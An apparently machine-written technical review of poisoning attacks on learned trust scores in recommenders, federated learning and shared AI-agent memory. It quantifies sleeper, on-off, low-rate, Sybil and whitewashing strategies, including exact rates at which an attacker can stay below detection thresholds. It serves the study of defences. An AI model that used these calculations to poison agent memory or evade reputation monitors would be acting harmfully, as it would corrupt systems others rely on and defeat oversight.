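# Data poisoning of learned trust scores: how slowly earned trust resists sustained attacks, and where it fails

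## Trust scores and the patient attacker

Data poisoning means feeding a learning system false or crafted data so that it learns what an attacker wants. Only part of the data has to be bad. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Munoz Gonzalez, 2019) defines poisoning as a coordinated attack on a fraction of the training set. Systems that learn from many outsiders often respond by keeping a trust score for each contributor, a number learned from past conduct, and giving more weight to data from those with high scores. If the score climbs slowly, anyone who wants real influence must first behave well for a long time. This discourages vandals, but its effect on a patient attacker, who is willing to behave honestly for long periods before or between harmful acts, is much less clear.

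Recommender systems, which suggest items such as films or books, predict one user's taste from other people's ratings, so sellers have an interest in manipulating the predictions. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami limit each rater's influence on the predictions to what the rater has earned through earlier ratings.

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or wearable devices, train one shared model. Each client keeps its own data and sends only a model update to a central server, so the server cannot check the data directly. The server combines the updates using a formula called an aggregation rule. In *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025), the server builds up a reputation for each client and uses it to weight that client's update in the average. Updates from clients with poor reputations count only in part or not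 at all.

Trust scores have most recently been applied to the memory of AI agents, which are language models that use tools and keep notes between sessions. In a store shared by several agents, a false note continues to affect decisions after the session in which it was written. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) scores every agent that writes to such a store and blocks it from writing or deleting once its score falls below 0.3. The defence in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) instead gives each entry a score that decays with age, and filters out low-scoring entries at retrieval. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cairn, a shared service in which agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. Cairn's default formula scores what is rated without considering the rater's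 own record, which matters when raters lie.

### The loop and its two targets

A trust score of this kind works as a loop. A contributor supplies data, a person or program judges it, the system updates the contributor's score, and the new score sets the weight of their next contribution. In Resnick and Sami's recommender, a rating of a film shifts the prediction for another user. If that user later rates the film, the system can check whether the shift made the prediction more accurate, and it adjusts the rater's influence accordingly. In *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, Bouchiha and Blanc (2026) run the loop once per training round. Their server raises the scores of clients whose updates lie close to the others, lowers the scores of the rest, and gives clients with higher scores more weight when it combines the next batch.

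The obvious target for an attacker is the model, whether that means the film predictions, the shared classifier or the agent's stored beliefs. The system also learns the trust score from data, so an attacker can poison the score too, by behaving well to raise it.

*Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in crowdsourcing, where a platform collects labels for the same items from many workers and combines the answers. The attack targets the Dawid-Skene model, a widely used method for estimating the true labels and each worker's reliability together. Malicious workers who always contradict the honest ones get a low reliability estimate and have little or no effect. Miao and colleagues had theirs agree with the honest workers on items they were unlikely to overturn anyway, and lie on items whose labels were easier to flip. The attacker maximises the number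 of flipped labels plus a constant times the malicious workers' total estimated reliability. Miao and colleagues assume the attacker can see all the honest labels, which is a worst case. All the labels are also processed in one batch, so the malicious workers earn trust across items rather than over time.

An attacker can build trust by sending only accurate contributions. A filter that checks contributions one at a time will find no errors during this period, and the contributions may even improve the model.

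### What the defence takes for granted

Whether slow trust works depends heavily on who judges conduct. Resnick and Sami use about the best judge possible, the user who received the prediction, though that user has to rate the item before anyone learns anything. Bouchiha and Blanc's server has no test data for scoring clients, so it measures how well each client agrees with the others. Agreement is a good signal if harmful updates look unusual. But Bouchiha and Blanc warn that attackers may craft updates that closely resemble honest ones, pass the filter and gain reputation, which their scheme tries to prevent. Younesi and colleagues point out that honest clients with rare data have the opposite problem, since their valid updates can look like anomalies.

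Some trust scores rely on even coarser evidence. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server checks only whether the model's error jumped after a round, and if it did, cuts the reputation of every client that took part. Honest clients regain their reputation in later, cleaner rounds, while attackers keep taking part in rounds where the error jumps.

A score can also measure the wrong thing. Chard and colleagues had a language model grade three comments from each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The grades had almost no correlation (0.02) with karma, the platform's own score. A second model, grading 3,306 of the comments, agreed with the first at 0.85, which suggests the grades are consistent. If they are also roughly accurate, karma tracks popularity, and an attacker could collect plenty of karma without being useful to anyone.

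How well a trust score resists attack also depends on how soon, and how often, anyone notices harm. In *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, Sirur and Muller simulated systems in which news of bad conduct is delayed. Attackers did clearly better in these systems than in ones without a delay, because they could commit more bad acts before their scores reflected the earlier ones.

Avoiding distrusted peers can prevent a system from collecting the evidence it needs to identify liars. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that chose which peers to call on, when some of those peers were liars. They measured detection by F1, a score that combines missed liars with false accusations and equals 1 when there are neither. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose peers at random and 0.94 when they chose them in proportion to their trust scores. It was only 0.07 when agents called only peers above a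 set score and confidence, because nobody called the suspects any more and so no new ratings of them arrived. A liar probably does little damage while nobody calls it, but the system can no longer tell it from an unfamiliar peer.

The score must also stay attached to the same party. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) observes that trust models assume long-lived identities, and that this assumption fails in real deployments because a cheat can change names. How often cheats do so depends on how much time or money a new identity takes, which can range from a minute's typing to a registration fee.

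Trust scores can resist an attack only while the attacker controls a limited share of the input. Bouchiha and Blanc's default test has 6 malicious workers out of 20. Cairn's scores held up against slander while the slanderers were a minority, but failed abruptly as their number approached that of the honest raters. Once the attacker controls more than half of the input, it determines the consensus, and a system that rewards agreement with the consensus starts rewarding the attack.

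### Four strategies

Take a product-rating site that gives new reviewers little weight and raises it as buyers confirm their reviews.

In a sleeper attack, the contributor behaves honestly until trust is high and then turns harmful. On the rating site, a reviewer writes accurate reviews of kettles and headphones for a year, then gives five stars to a dangerous phone charger. Bhardwaj considers this the hardest form of memory poisoning to detect. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru call such attackers by an older name, "traitors", in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*.

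An on-off attack alternates honest and harmful phases so that the score never falls far. The reviewer posts fakes for a week, returns to honest reviews until the score recovers, and starts again. The attack's success depends largely on the forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which many systems multiply old evidence at each step so that recent conduct counts more. *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (2021) recommends giving recent evidence extra weight so that the score drops sharply when an attack begins. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Attacks and Defences* describes the drawback of forgetting, which is that an attacker who learns how long old evidence counts can misbehave, wait, and return with a clean record. Both points are right, and the usual compromise is to raise scores slowly after good conduct and lower them quickly after bad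 conduct.

Low-rate injection is a steady stream of harmful inputs, each too small or too rare to catch alone. Here the reviewer adds half a star when rating a certain brand and rates everything else honestly, so any one inflated rating looks like a difference of taste. Younesi and colleagues built a federated version to test their own defence. The malicious client blends its honest update with a synthetic one and adds a small, persistent drift that they designed to be undetectable in a single round. The slow-poisoning attack in *DGTEN* (2025) is similar: the number of fabricated endorsements starts low and grows linearly, so no single snapshot shows a jump.

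An attacker can manufacture trust by secretly running many accounts, called Sybil identities, that collude with one another. For example, a seller could open forty accounts, have them confirm one another's reviews, and then use them all to attack a rival's product. This weakens the protection that comes from making trust slow to earn. Hoffman and colleagues explain that colluders can generate verifiable positive feedback faster than honest members do, and so raise their scores faster. Researchers had seen this pattern in Maze, a file-sharing system. Colluders can also work in shifts, with some teams rebuilding their scores while others cheat, which turns the on-off attack into a continuous one.

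A sudden burst of ratings from new accounts has little effect on a site like this. Suppose a toaster has 40 ratings from established reviewers, averaging 4.0 stars, and a new account's rating counts one-twentieth as much as an established reviewer's. If twenty new accounts all give one star on the same afternoon, their ratings together count as much as one established reviewer's, and the average falls from 4.00 to 3.93. Twenty established reviewers doing the same would lower it to 3.00. A system may also detect the burst itself. Bhardwaj's, for example, counts an abnormal rush of writes as bad conduct in itself.

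That protection comes from the low starting weight, which is far from universal. *SuperLocalMemory* starts every agent at 1.0 according to its formula, although its tests start them at 0.667. *Fast, Private, and Protected* starts every client at the maximum reputation of 1, and reputation determines a client's chance of being selected for a round. An attacker doesn't need to earn trust before the first attack on such systems.

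Sleeper and on-off attacks need a lasting identity because the attacker has to earn and use trust under the same name. Low-rate injection mainly needs sustained effort, since its small pushes add up only over many rounds, though the attacker can spread them across several accounts. Sybil collusion needs lasting accounts if newcomers start with little weight, but having many accounts is enough if they start with full weight.

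### Starting again under a new name

A reviewer caught posting fake reviews can close the account and open another. This is called whitewashing, which ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, defines as resetting a poor reputation by rejoining with a new identity. It is worthwhile whenever the benefit of swapping a bad reputation for a newcomer's outweighs the effort and expense of opening a new account. Hoffman and colleagues find that systems that count only negative feedback are especially vulnerable, because a newcomer has the same score as someone with years of good conduct.

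Starting newcomers with low scores reduces what an attacker gains by returning under a new identity. Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. This preserves a good deal of cooperation, but it also burdens honest newcomers, and Friedman and Resnick regard some such burden as inherent where identities are easy to replace. Charging a fee for each account, or making it wait before it can act, discourages re-entry more directly. eCampusOntario suggests holding the fee in escrow and returning it to users who behave. It also notes that when newcomers start with low scores, a system can't distinguish them from demoted veterans unless it also counts interactions. Cairn addresses this by reporting a confidence value alongside the score, so an unrated tool has a score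 of 0.5 with zero confidence.

If a trust score discounts old evidence, an attacker can escape a bad record without taking a new name. Evidence in Cairn loses half its weight every three days. In Chard and colleagues' simulation, the scorer flagged 95% of the agents that answered correctly at first and then began answering incorrectly. But a flagged agent drew little traffic and its bad record faded, so other agents tried it again and the scorer had to flag it again.

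### Delay, cost and prevention

A defence that makes attackers wait delays the harm. It may also require them to give something up along the way, such as account fees, labour, or the value of their honest contributions. Prevention means keeping harm below some limit however long the attacker waits. Resnick and Sami aim for prevention by capping the total damage that a fixed number of fake identities can do.

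Evidence that a trust score delays attackers doesn't show that earning trust takes them much effort or money. If trust grows with each contribution rather than with each month, a script can get through the honest phase overnight. An attacker who would have taken part anyway, such as a genuine reviewer whom a seller later bribes, earns trust with no extra effort. Even when earning trust is expensive, the expense deters an attacker only if it exceeds the gain from the attack. eCampusOntario describes a seller who builds a good reputation on many small sales, takes the money on one huge sale and leaves. Building that reputation takes a fixed amount of effort and money, so whether a slow trust score protects anyone from such a seller depends on how large a sale the site lets a trusted seller make.

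## How slow trust makes an attack expensive

The rule that turns conduct into a score determines how much honest conduct an attacker must supply and how much harm the attacker can then do. Most published systems use one of a few simple rules, so we can calculate both with a little arithmetic. The examples below are original calculations from these rules, except for the few credited to a source. The early ones assume that someone judges every act correctly, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

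### Counting good and bad acts

The most common rule estimates how likely a contributor's next act is to be good. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed it for online marketplaces, where buyers and sellers rate one another:

score = (α + good) / (α + β + good + bad)

"Good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad acts on record. The score is named after the beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each success rate is given the record so far, and equals the mean of that curve. The constants α and β are the prior, the numbers of imaginary good and bad acts each contributor starts with. Jøsang and Ismail set both to 1, so a newcomer starts at 0.5, and someone with seven good acts and one bad one scores 8/10. Bhardwaj tests agent memory with α = 2 and β = 1, written Beta(2,1), which starts newcomers at 0.667. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt,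 2026) uses the same prior to score AI agents that report one another for breaking a platform's rules.

Suppose a sleeper starts from Beta(2,1) and performs 100 good acts, which raises its score to 102/103, or 0.990. If it then commits only harmful acts, its score after 100 of them is still 102/203, or 0.50. If the system blocks anyone below 0.3, the threshold in Bhardwaj's system, it blocks the sleeper only after the 238th harmful act. It would block a newcomer who did only harm after four.

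With no forgetting and a blocking threshold t, each further honest act lets an attacker commit (1 − t)/t more harmful ones before being blocked, which is 2.33 at a threshold of 0.3. A sleeper with 1,000 good acts can therefore commit 2,338 bad ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces the rate to one harmful act for every nine honest ones, and the sleeper with 100 good acts drops below the threshold at the 11th bad act. But an honest contributor who is right 85% of the time also ends up below 0.9 and stays there. Using the score as a weight instead of blocking gives limited protection, because the same sleeper's first 100 bad acts would still carry as much weight as about 69 acts by a fully trusted contributor.

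Honest acts also provide better cover for an attack when they cost little. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned through honest sales and by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through. One remedy in Jøsang and Ismail's system is to weight feedback by the value of the transaction. If a $1,000 sale counts as one act, a hundred honest $10 sales together also count as one, and raise a seller's score from 0.5 to only 0.667. Without the weighting, they would raise it to 0.990. This remedy requires a value for each transaction, which a marketplace has but a server that receives model updates usually doesn't.

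### Letting old evidence fade

A forgetting factor limits how much cover an attacker can store. At each step the system multiplies both counts by the factor, λ, and then adds 1 to the count that the new act belongs to:

good = λ × (old good) + 1 after a good act, or λ × (old good) after a bad one

The count of bad acts follows the same rule in reverse. An act from k steps ago counts λ^k as much as a new one, so nothing fades if λ = 1. Jøsang and Ismail give the example of 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. Their formula returns the score to exactly 0.5 with λ = 1, but gives 0.14 with λ = 0.9.

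ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, show that forgetting limits how much evidence a score can hold, and conclude that this can make strong certainty about anyone impossible. If λ is the forgetting factor, the observed acts add up to no more than 1/(1 − λ), however long the record. For a factor of 0.98, the limit is 50 acts.

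That ceiling limits how much a sleeper can gain from a long honest phase. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a federated learning system with no central server, lets the prior fade along with everything else, so each bad act multiplies the score by the forgetting factor. With a factor of 0.98, a contributor's score that starts near 1 after a long clean record falls below 0.3 at the 60th bad act, whether the honest phase lasted 500 acts or 5,000.

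The same fading helps the on-off attacker, who needs about 97 good acts to raise the score from just below 0.3 back to 0.9. The sleeper in the no-forgetting example, who fell below 0.3 after 238 bad acts, would need 2,049 good acts to do the same.

| Forgetting factor | Most evidence held (acts) | Bad acts to fall below 0.3 | Good acts to return to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 12 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 24 | 39 |
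| 0.98 | 50 | 60 | 97 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 120 | 194 |
| 1 (no forgetting, after 100 good acts) | no limit | 238 | 2,049 |

In every row with forgetting, regaining trust takes about 1.6 times as many acts as losing it. Lowering the forgetting factor exposes sleepers sooner, but it also lets on-off attackers regain trust sooner, in the same proportion.

An attacker can avoid being blocked by stopping before its score reaches the threshold. Starting at 0.9 with a factor of 0.98, it can commit 54 harmful acts, stop at 0.302, perform 97 good acts and begin again. It can repeat this cycle indefinitely, with about 36% of its acts harmful. If the score also serves as a weight, the harm over a full cycle is about a fifth of what a fully trusted contributor could do by attacking at every step. Alternating good and bad acts does slightly more harm, about a quarter of that maximum, because the score stays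 near 0.5 and half the acts are harmful at about half weight. Fading trust therefore prevents most, but not all, of the harm from a persistent attacker whose harmful acts the system always catches.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) reports that some simulated attackers regained reputation around rounds 40 to 50 by temporarily sending honest updates. It tracks client reputations with a moving average, which works like the Beta score with forgetting but without a prior. The paper credits the averaging factor of 0.9 with preventing a rapid recovery, but the formula alone offers little such protection. If each clean round earns the top score, ten of them raise a plain moving average from 0.3 to 0.76.

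ElSalamouny and colleagues found no established method for choosing the forgetting factor. One proposal they cite sets it to 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of acts over which conduct stays stable, but gives no way to estimate m. Choosing the factor is even harder against a patient attacker, who decides when to change conduct. If a contributor's conduct never changes, forgetting only discards information.

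Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, varied the forgetting factor among language-model agents that negotiate repeatedly in groups of five, where one agent secretly wants the talks to fail. Detection rates for this saboteur were 86.5% at a factor of 0.5, 89.8% at 0.7, 91.0% at 0.9 and 89.8% with no forgetting. The differences are small, probably because the saboteur has the same aim in every game. A saboteur that cooperated for the first twenty games would be a much harder test of the factor. Jia and colleagues' theory has a similar gap. They prove that the expected scores of honest and malicious clients separate if each group's success rate stays constant, but they caution that the result doesn't cover adaptive attackers.

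Sarker and colleagues also found that identifying the saboteur wasn't enough. Trust scores raised the rate of agreement by up to 23 percentage points, but only when agents had explicit guidance on using them. A low score hinders an attacker only if it changes somebody's decision.

### Making penalties larger than rewards

Forgetting speeds up both punishment and forgiveness, so designers often make bad acts count for more than good ones. The simplest way is to add a small amount to the score for a good act and subtract a larger amount for a bad one. Bhardwaj adds 0.01 when a write to memory agrees with earlier content and subtracts 0.02 when it contradicts that content. As the agent's record grows, both amounts shrink by the same proportion, so the penalty stays twice the reward. Bouchiha and Blanc build a similar imbalance into a moving average and add a factor that rises with the number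 of tasks a client has completed.

With these steps, an attacker whom the system always catches needs two honest acts to make up for each harmful one. Real judges miss things, though, and a harmful act that nobody detects looks like a good act and earns the reward. Let h be the share of the attacker's acts that are harmful and d the chance of detecting each one. The expected change in the score per act is

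0.01 × (1 − hd) − 0.02 × hd = 0.01 − 0.03hd

so on average the score doesn't fall as long as hd is at most 1/3. With perfect detection the attacker can make one act in three harmful. If the system catches half of the harmful acts, two in three can be harmful. And if it catches a third or fewer, every single act can be harmful at no expected cost in trust. At that point the score no longer restrains the attacker at all, and below it constant poisoning actually raises the score.

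If each unflagged act earns a reward R and each flagged act incurs a penalty P, a contributor loses trust over time when the system flags more than R/(R + P) of their acts. A heavier penalty lowers this threshold for attackers and honest contributors alike. At a detection rate of 10%, the penalty must be more than nine times the reward for constant poisoning to lower an attacker's trust. Under a nine-to-one penalty, an honest contributor wrongly flagged more than one time in ten loses trust too. No choice of reward and penalty can separate an attacker from an honest contributor who is flagged at the same rate. Suppose the system wrongly flags some honest contributors 5% of the time, detects 50% of harmful acts, and never flags an attacker's honest acts because they are so ordinary. The attacker can then make one act in ten harmful and be flagged as often as those honest contributors.

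In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, by contrast, clients regain reputation faster than they lose it. The server multiplies a client's reputation by 0.85 after a bad round and by 1.2 after an approved one, up to a maximum of 1. Since 0.85 × 1.2 is 1.02, one approved round more than makes up for a bad one, and a client that alternates between the two can keep its reputation between 0.85 and 1 indefinitely. The same rule lets honest clients recover quickly after sharing a round with an attacker.

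Ye and Steinhardt analyse "reputation laundering", the mixing of honest and harmful acts. In their simulations, some agents file false reports to get competitors removed. Under the plain Beta score, an agent that files two false reports for every true one keeps a positive reputation indefinitely (1/3 by the formula). Counting each false report three times lowers the score, but an agent whose reports are half false still levels off at 0.25 and can then keep lying without further loss.

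Ye and Steinhardt's solution is an escalating penalty, in which the second false report is penalized twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The total penalty then grows roughly with the square of the number of false reports, while the total reward grows only in proportion to the number of true ones, so an attacker cannot maintain its score by mixing the two in a fixed ratio. In tests on twelve combinations of environment and attacker, the escalating penalty distinguished rule-breakers from compliant agents better than the plain Beta score in ten.

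Each of those runs lasted only 15 rounds, and escalating penalties become harsh over longer periods. For an honest reporter who is wrong 5% of the time, the plain Beta score settles near 0.95. With the first penalty set at three times the reward, the escalating score is about 0.54 after 200 reports and 0.20 after 1,000, even though the reporter is just as reliable as before. In Ye and Steinhardt's system, a low score reduces the influence of an agent's later reports but doesn't remove the agent, so underrating an honest reporter does less harm. A designer could let old penalties fade, but that would also benefit on-off attackers.

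A system can also withhold credit until a contributor completes an unbroken run of good conduct. *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with runs of, for example, ten rounds. If a system adds 0.01 for each completed run of ten and still subtracts 0.02 for each detected harmful act, the score falls when the system flags more than about 4% of the contributor's acts, compared with 33% when every good act earns credit. At a detection rate of one third, an attacker can then make about 12% of its acts harmful without lowering its score, instead of all of them. Honest contributors face the same 4% limit, so the rule suits systems that rarely raise false alarms.

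### What more identities buy

These figures all assume that the attacker uses one identity. Under Beta(2,1) with no forgetting and a block at 0.3, each fresh account gets four harmful acts before the block, without any honest work. Sixty fresh accounts therefore do 240 harmful acts, slightly more than the sleeper gets from one account after 100 honest acts. The honest phase is worthwhile only if sixty new accounts take more effort or money than a hundred honest acts.

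An attacker can also multiply the harm by earning trust with several identities. Ten sleepers with 100 good acts each can commit 2,380 harmful acts in total. They need ten times as much honest work as one sleeper but no more waiting time, because all ten can build their records at once. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, three identities are enough to keep an on-off attack going without a break, since each can attack for 54 of every 151 steps while the others recover. Undetected harm is the easiest to scale, since twenty identities that each stay at the break-even rate do twenty times the harm of one without losing trust on average. Jøsang and Ismail avoid the problem by assuming that nobody can change identity.

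A low starting weight limits the influence of new accounts. Jøsang and Ismail's system can discount each rating according to the rater's own record, so that a rater with no record has no influence. But under their formula, a rater with no bad reports has a weight of 0.5 after three good ones and 0.63 after five. A few colluding accounts could supply those reports in minutes, so a low starting weight makes trust slow to earn only if the weight also grows slowly.

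A more sceptical prior makes trust slower to earn. Beta(1,9) starts newcomers at 0.1 and requires 80 good acts to reach 0.9, whereas Beta(2,1) requires seven. Where the score sets a weight, sixty fresh accounts have little effect under Beta(1,9). The sceptical prior does little against a sleeper, which earns trust before it attacks. After 100 good acts, a sleeper still needs 227 bad ones to fall below 0.3, only slightly fewer than the 238 needed under Beta(2,1).

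Jia and colleagues restrict newcomers by time and by experience. For its first 100 cycles, a new identity can't coordinate the combining of updates or take part in votes that need a large majority. The system also excludes it from sensitive operations until it has about ten interactions on record. This second rule works only if the forgetting factor is high enough. At their factor of 0.95, the evidence can build up to 20 interactions, so clients do qualify. At 0.9 it would never reach ten, and the system would exclude every client permanently. Neither restriction lowers the weight of a newcomer's own model update. That weight depends on the starting score of 0.5, so the update counts at least half as much as one from any established client with the same amount of data.

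### What honest newcomers pay

Slow trust limits honest newcomers as much as attackers. Suppose a contributor starts with a weight of 0.1 and gains 0.01 with each accepted contribution. Reaching the full weight of 1 then takes 90 contributions, during which the newcomer loses influence equal to about 41 full-weight contributions. If one newcomer in a hundred is an attacker, 99 honest people lose this influence for every attacker, who can accept the loss as preparation for an attack.

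Trust takes longest to earn for contributors whose good work looks unusual. With a reward of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.02, a newcomer wrongly flagged 5% of the time needs about 94 contributions to climb from 0.1 to 0.9. A newcomer wrongly flagged 20% of the time needs about 200, and one wrongly flagged a third of the time never reaches 0.9. Honest clients with rare data are the most likely to be wrongly flagged, and their data may be what the model most lacks. People who contribute only a few times stay near the starting score under any of these rules, so a system that depends on many occasional contributors loses much of what they offer.

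*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Luxembourg, calls Friedman and Resnick's dues-paying convention inefficient and turns to two alternatives, charging for identifiers and having each person commit to one. A fee lets an honest newcomer's data count from the first day, but it is hard to set, because an amount that deters a volunteer may be trivial to someone planning a large fraud. Committing each person to a single identifier removes the main reason to distrust newcomers, since nobody can return under a new one. The system must then verify that each account belongs to a different person, which is difficult without asking people who they are.

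## Proofs about influence that must be earned

Each calculation so far assumed a particular strategy and chance of detecting it. A proof can bound the harm from every strategy possible within a model, including those nobody has thought of yet. Resnick and Sami proved such a bound for their recommender algorithm, the Influence Limiter, which keeps a running balance of each rater's help and harm.

### A balance of help and harm

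The algorithm protects one target user at a time, or a group of users who all receive the same predictions. Each time another user rates a film, the system records its prediction of the target's rating just before and just after. Once the target has rated the film, any reduction in error counts as help from that rater, and any increase counts as harm.

The rater's record then limits what the next rating can do:

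largest harm allowed = c/n + total help so far − total harm so far

The designer chooses n, the number of fake identities to withstand, and c, the total damage to tolerate from them. If a rating could do more damage than the limit allows, the system reduces its effect on the prediction until the worst-case damage is within the limit.

Suppose predictions run from 0 (Tara will dislike the film) to 1 (she will like it), and the error is the squared distance from her verdict. A rating that moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8 helps by 0.21 if Tara likes the film, because the error falls from 0.25 to 0.04. If she dislikes it, the error rises to 0.64, a harm of 0.39. With n = 1,000 and c = 1, a new rater may do at most 0.001 of harm, so the system moves the prediction only from 0.5 to about 0.501.

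A good rater soon gains influence. If Tara likes the film, the rater gains almost another 0.001, which nearly doubles the limit. After ten correct ratings like this in a row, the limit reaches 0.55, and the eleventh rating has its full effect.

Raters earn credit only by changing the prediction, so they gain nothing by repeating what it already reflects. Fake accounts can't vouch for each other, because credit comes only from Tara's own ratings. Resnick and Sami point out that a rater who wants as much influence as possible should therefore rate honestly.

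### Why waiting doesn't raise the total

Resnick and Sami call a recommender (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n fake identities can't cause more than c of immediate damage, summed over all items. The Influence Limiter meets this definition under mild technical assumptions, because each identity's balance starts at c/n and no rating can take it below zero. An identity's total harm therefore never exceeds its total help by more than c/n, and the combined harm of n identities never exceeds their combined help by more than c. The bound doesn't depend on how long the attacker waits or how many honest raters there are.

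With n = 1,000 and c = 1 again, a sleeper that has given 5 units of help, which takes about 32 correct ratings in the film example, can do up to 5.001 units of harm. That is enough to push about 13 predictions from 0.5 to 0.8 for films that Tara dislikes. After doing that much harm, the sleeper has a balance of zero and no influence left, and its ratings have added a net 0.001 to the error of Tara's predictions. If all 1,000 identities follow the same plan, they give 5,000 units of help and then do 5,001 units of harm, for a net damage of 1 unit.

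So the algorithm prevents net harm, but it only delays the burst of harm at the end. That may be acceptable to Tara, who got better predictions first. But if the target is a group, someone who joins after the honest phase is harmed without having benefited from it. A designer could let unused credit fade over time. This wouldn't weaken the bound, since fading only lowers the limits, but honest raters would lose influence too.

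An attacker who abandons a used-up account and opens a new one gets another 0.001. So n must count every identity the attacker ever uses, including any they switch to between training rounds.

### What honest raters lose

While an honest newcomer's influence is small, the system discards most of the information in their ratings. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information lost from each honest rater, over everything they ever rate, is at most a constant times log(n/c). The loss grows this slowly because influence can double with each correct rating, as in the film example. Raising n from a thousand to a million makes the starting limit a thousand times smaller, but a perfect rater needs only about ten more correct ratings to make up for it. Real raters are less accurate and take longer, but the loss is still a small share of the information from someone who rates 500 films.

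Resnick and Sami proved that no (n, c)-robust algorithm can reduce this loss by more than a constant factor. In the worst case, every such algorithm must discard information on the order of log(n/c) from each genuine rater. Their proof relies on attackers who simply guess.

Suppose 1,000 fake accounts rate films by tossing coins. After five ratings each, about 31 will have been right every time. If the system gives full influence to anyone with five correct ratings, these 31 guessers can move predictions. A random move from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2 adds 0.09 to the error on average, because it is equally likely to reduce the error by 0.21 or increase it by 0.39. If each guesser's next rating is of a different film, together they add about 2.8 units of error, well over the permitted 1. After ten ratings, only about one guesser still has a perfect record, so trusting perfect records is much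 safer. But an informed rater's first few ratings look the same as a lucky guesser's, so the system has to limit the influence of both.

If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, no record of correct ratings is long enough to rule out luck. Among about a million accounts that guess, one will get twenty ratings right in a row, and among a billion, one will get thirty. Resnick and Sami conclude that a recommender that resists unlimited fake identities must discard all information from genuine raters, which makes it useless. Something other than the ratings, such as a fee or an identity check, has to limit the number of accounts.

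Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, likewise argues that rate limits, and penalties larger than rewards, work only if identities cost something. Prost also cites Cheng and Friedman's proof that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, while some asymmetric ones are. A symmetric function treats all identities alike, whereas an asymmetric one can, for example, score everyone from one user's viewpoint.

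### Harm that never reaches the balance

The guarantee covers only the damage that the system measures, and the system measures only each rating's immediate effect on the prediction. Suppose a recommender reacts weakly to one enthusiastic rating but strongly when two raters agree. An attacker praises a bad film, and the system attributes a small harm to the attacker. An honest rater who happens to like the film then praises it too, the prediction jumps, and the system attributes most of the harm to the honest rater. Resnick and Sami consider such indirect attacks a serious threat in recommender systems, where an attacker who knows the algorithm can work out how a rating will affect later predictions.

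*Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets* (Kutty and Sami, 2011) extends the method to these attacks. It treats each contributor as a trader in a simulated prediction market, with a budget that grows when their report improves the forecast and shrinks when it worsens it. A bigger budget lets a trader change the forecast more, and an honest trader's budget grows exponentially on average. Attackers can choose when to report and can use everything reported so far, but not honest reports that have yet to arrive. The paper compares the resulting forecasts with those of an imaginary algorithm that knows who is honest, so the comparison also includes indirect damage.

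Kutty and Sami prove that the total shortfall stays bounded, but their proof needs a much better judge than Tara. After each item, the system must learn the true parameters of the process that produced the outcome. For a coin, that means its exact bias, not just the result of one toss. Few real systems get such information. When the system sees only the outcome, Kutty and Sami can still limit the damage and the information lost, but they don't claim that the total shortfall stays bounded.

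If an attacker lowers the prediction for a good film, Tara may never watch or rate it, and then the system records no harm. Slander can therefore be safer for the attacker than false praise. Resnick and Sami list correcting for this selection bias as future work. In Prost's simulations of MagMell, a proposed reputation system for scientific publishing, the system also rarely had enough evidence to settle whether a criticism was justified.

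Delayed verdicts also weaken the guarantee, because the formula assumes that each item gets a verdict before the next is rated. If verdicts come late, a rater with a balance of 0.39 could push fifty predictions from 0.5 to 0.8 in one evening, before Tara has watched any of the films, and do up to 19.5 units of harm. A safer version would reserve enough of the rater's balance to cover the worst-case harm of every rating still awaiting a verdict, but honest raters would then have to wait for Tara too.

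The most important gap for a patient attacker is that the limit on damage counts prediction error without weighting it by the money at stake. Resnick and Sami deliberately limit net damage rather than damage on any single item, because this lets informative raters gain more influence. A reviewer can therefore offset harm on expensive items with help on inexpensive ones, an inference from their definition that they don't discuss. Suppose one unit of prediction error costs buyers $10 when they shop for phone cases and $1,000 when they shop for laptops. A reviewer who gives 5 units of help on phone cases saves buyers $50. The same reviewer can then do 5 units of harm on laptops, which costs buyers $5,000, and still show no net damage. Simulated traders who cheat only on expensive items use the same strategy.

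Resnick and Sami argue that attackers have no incentive to attack once the damage is limited. That holds if the attacker's gain is roughly proportional to the net error, but a seller may need to mislead buyers about only one product. Weighting each item's error by its stakes, much as Jøsang and Ismail weight feedback by transaction value, would fix this, and the bookkeeping argument would still work. But the system would have to know the stakes before it let a rating count. Influence that carries over between subjects makes the problem worse. Kutty and Sami want budgets to be portable from one market to another, which would help honest experts but also let an attacker earn influence where little is at stake and use it elsewhere.

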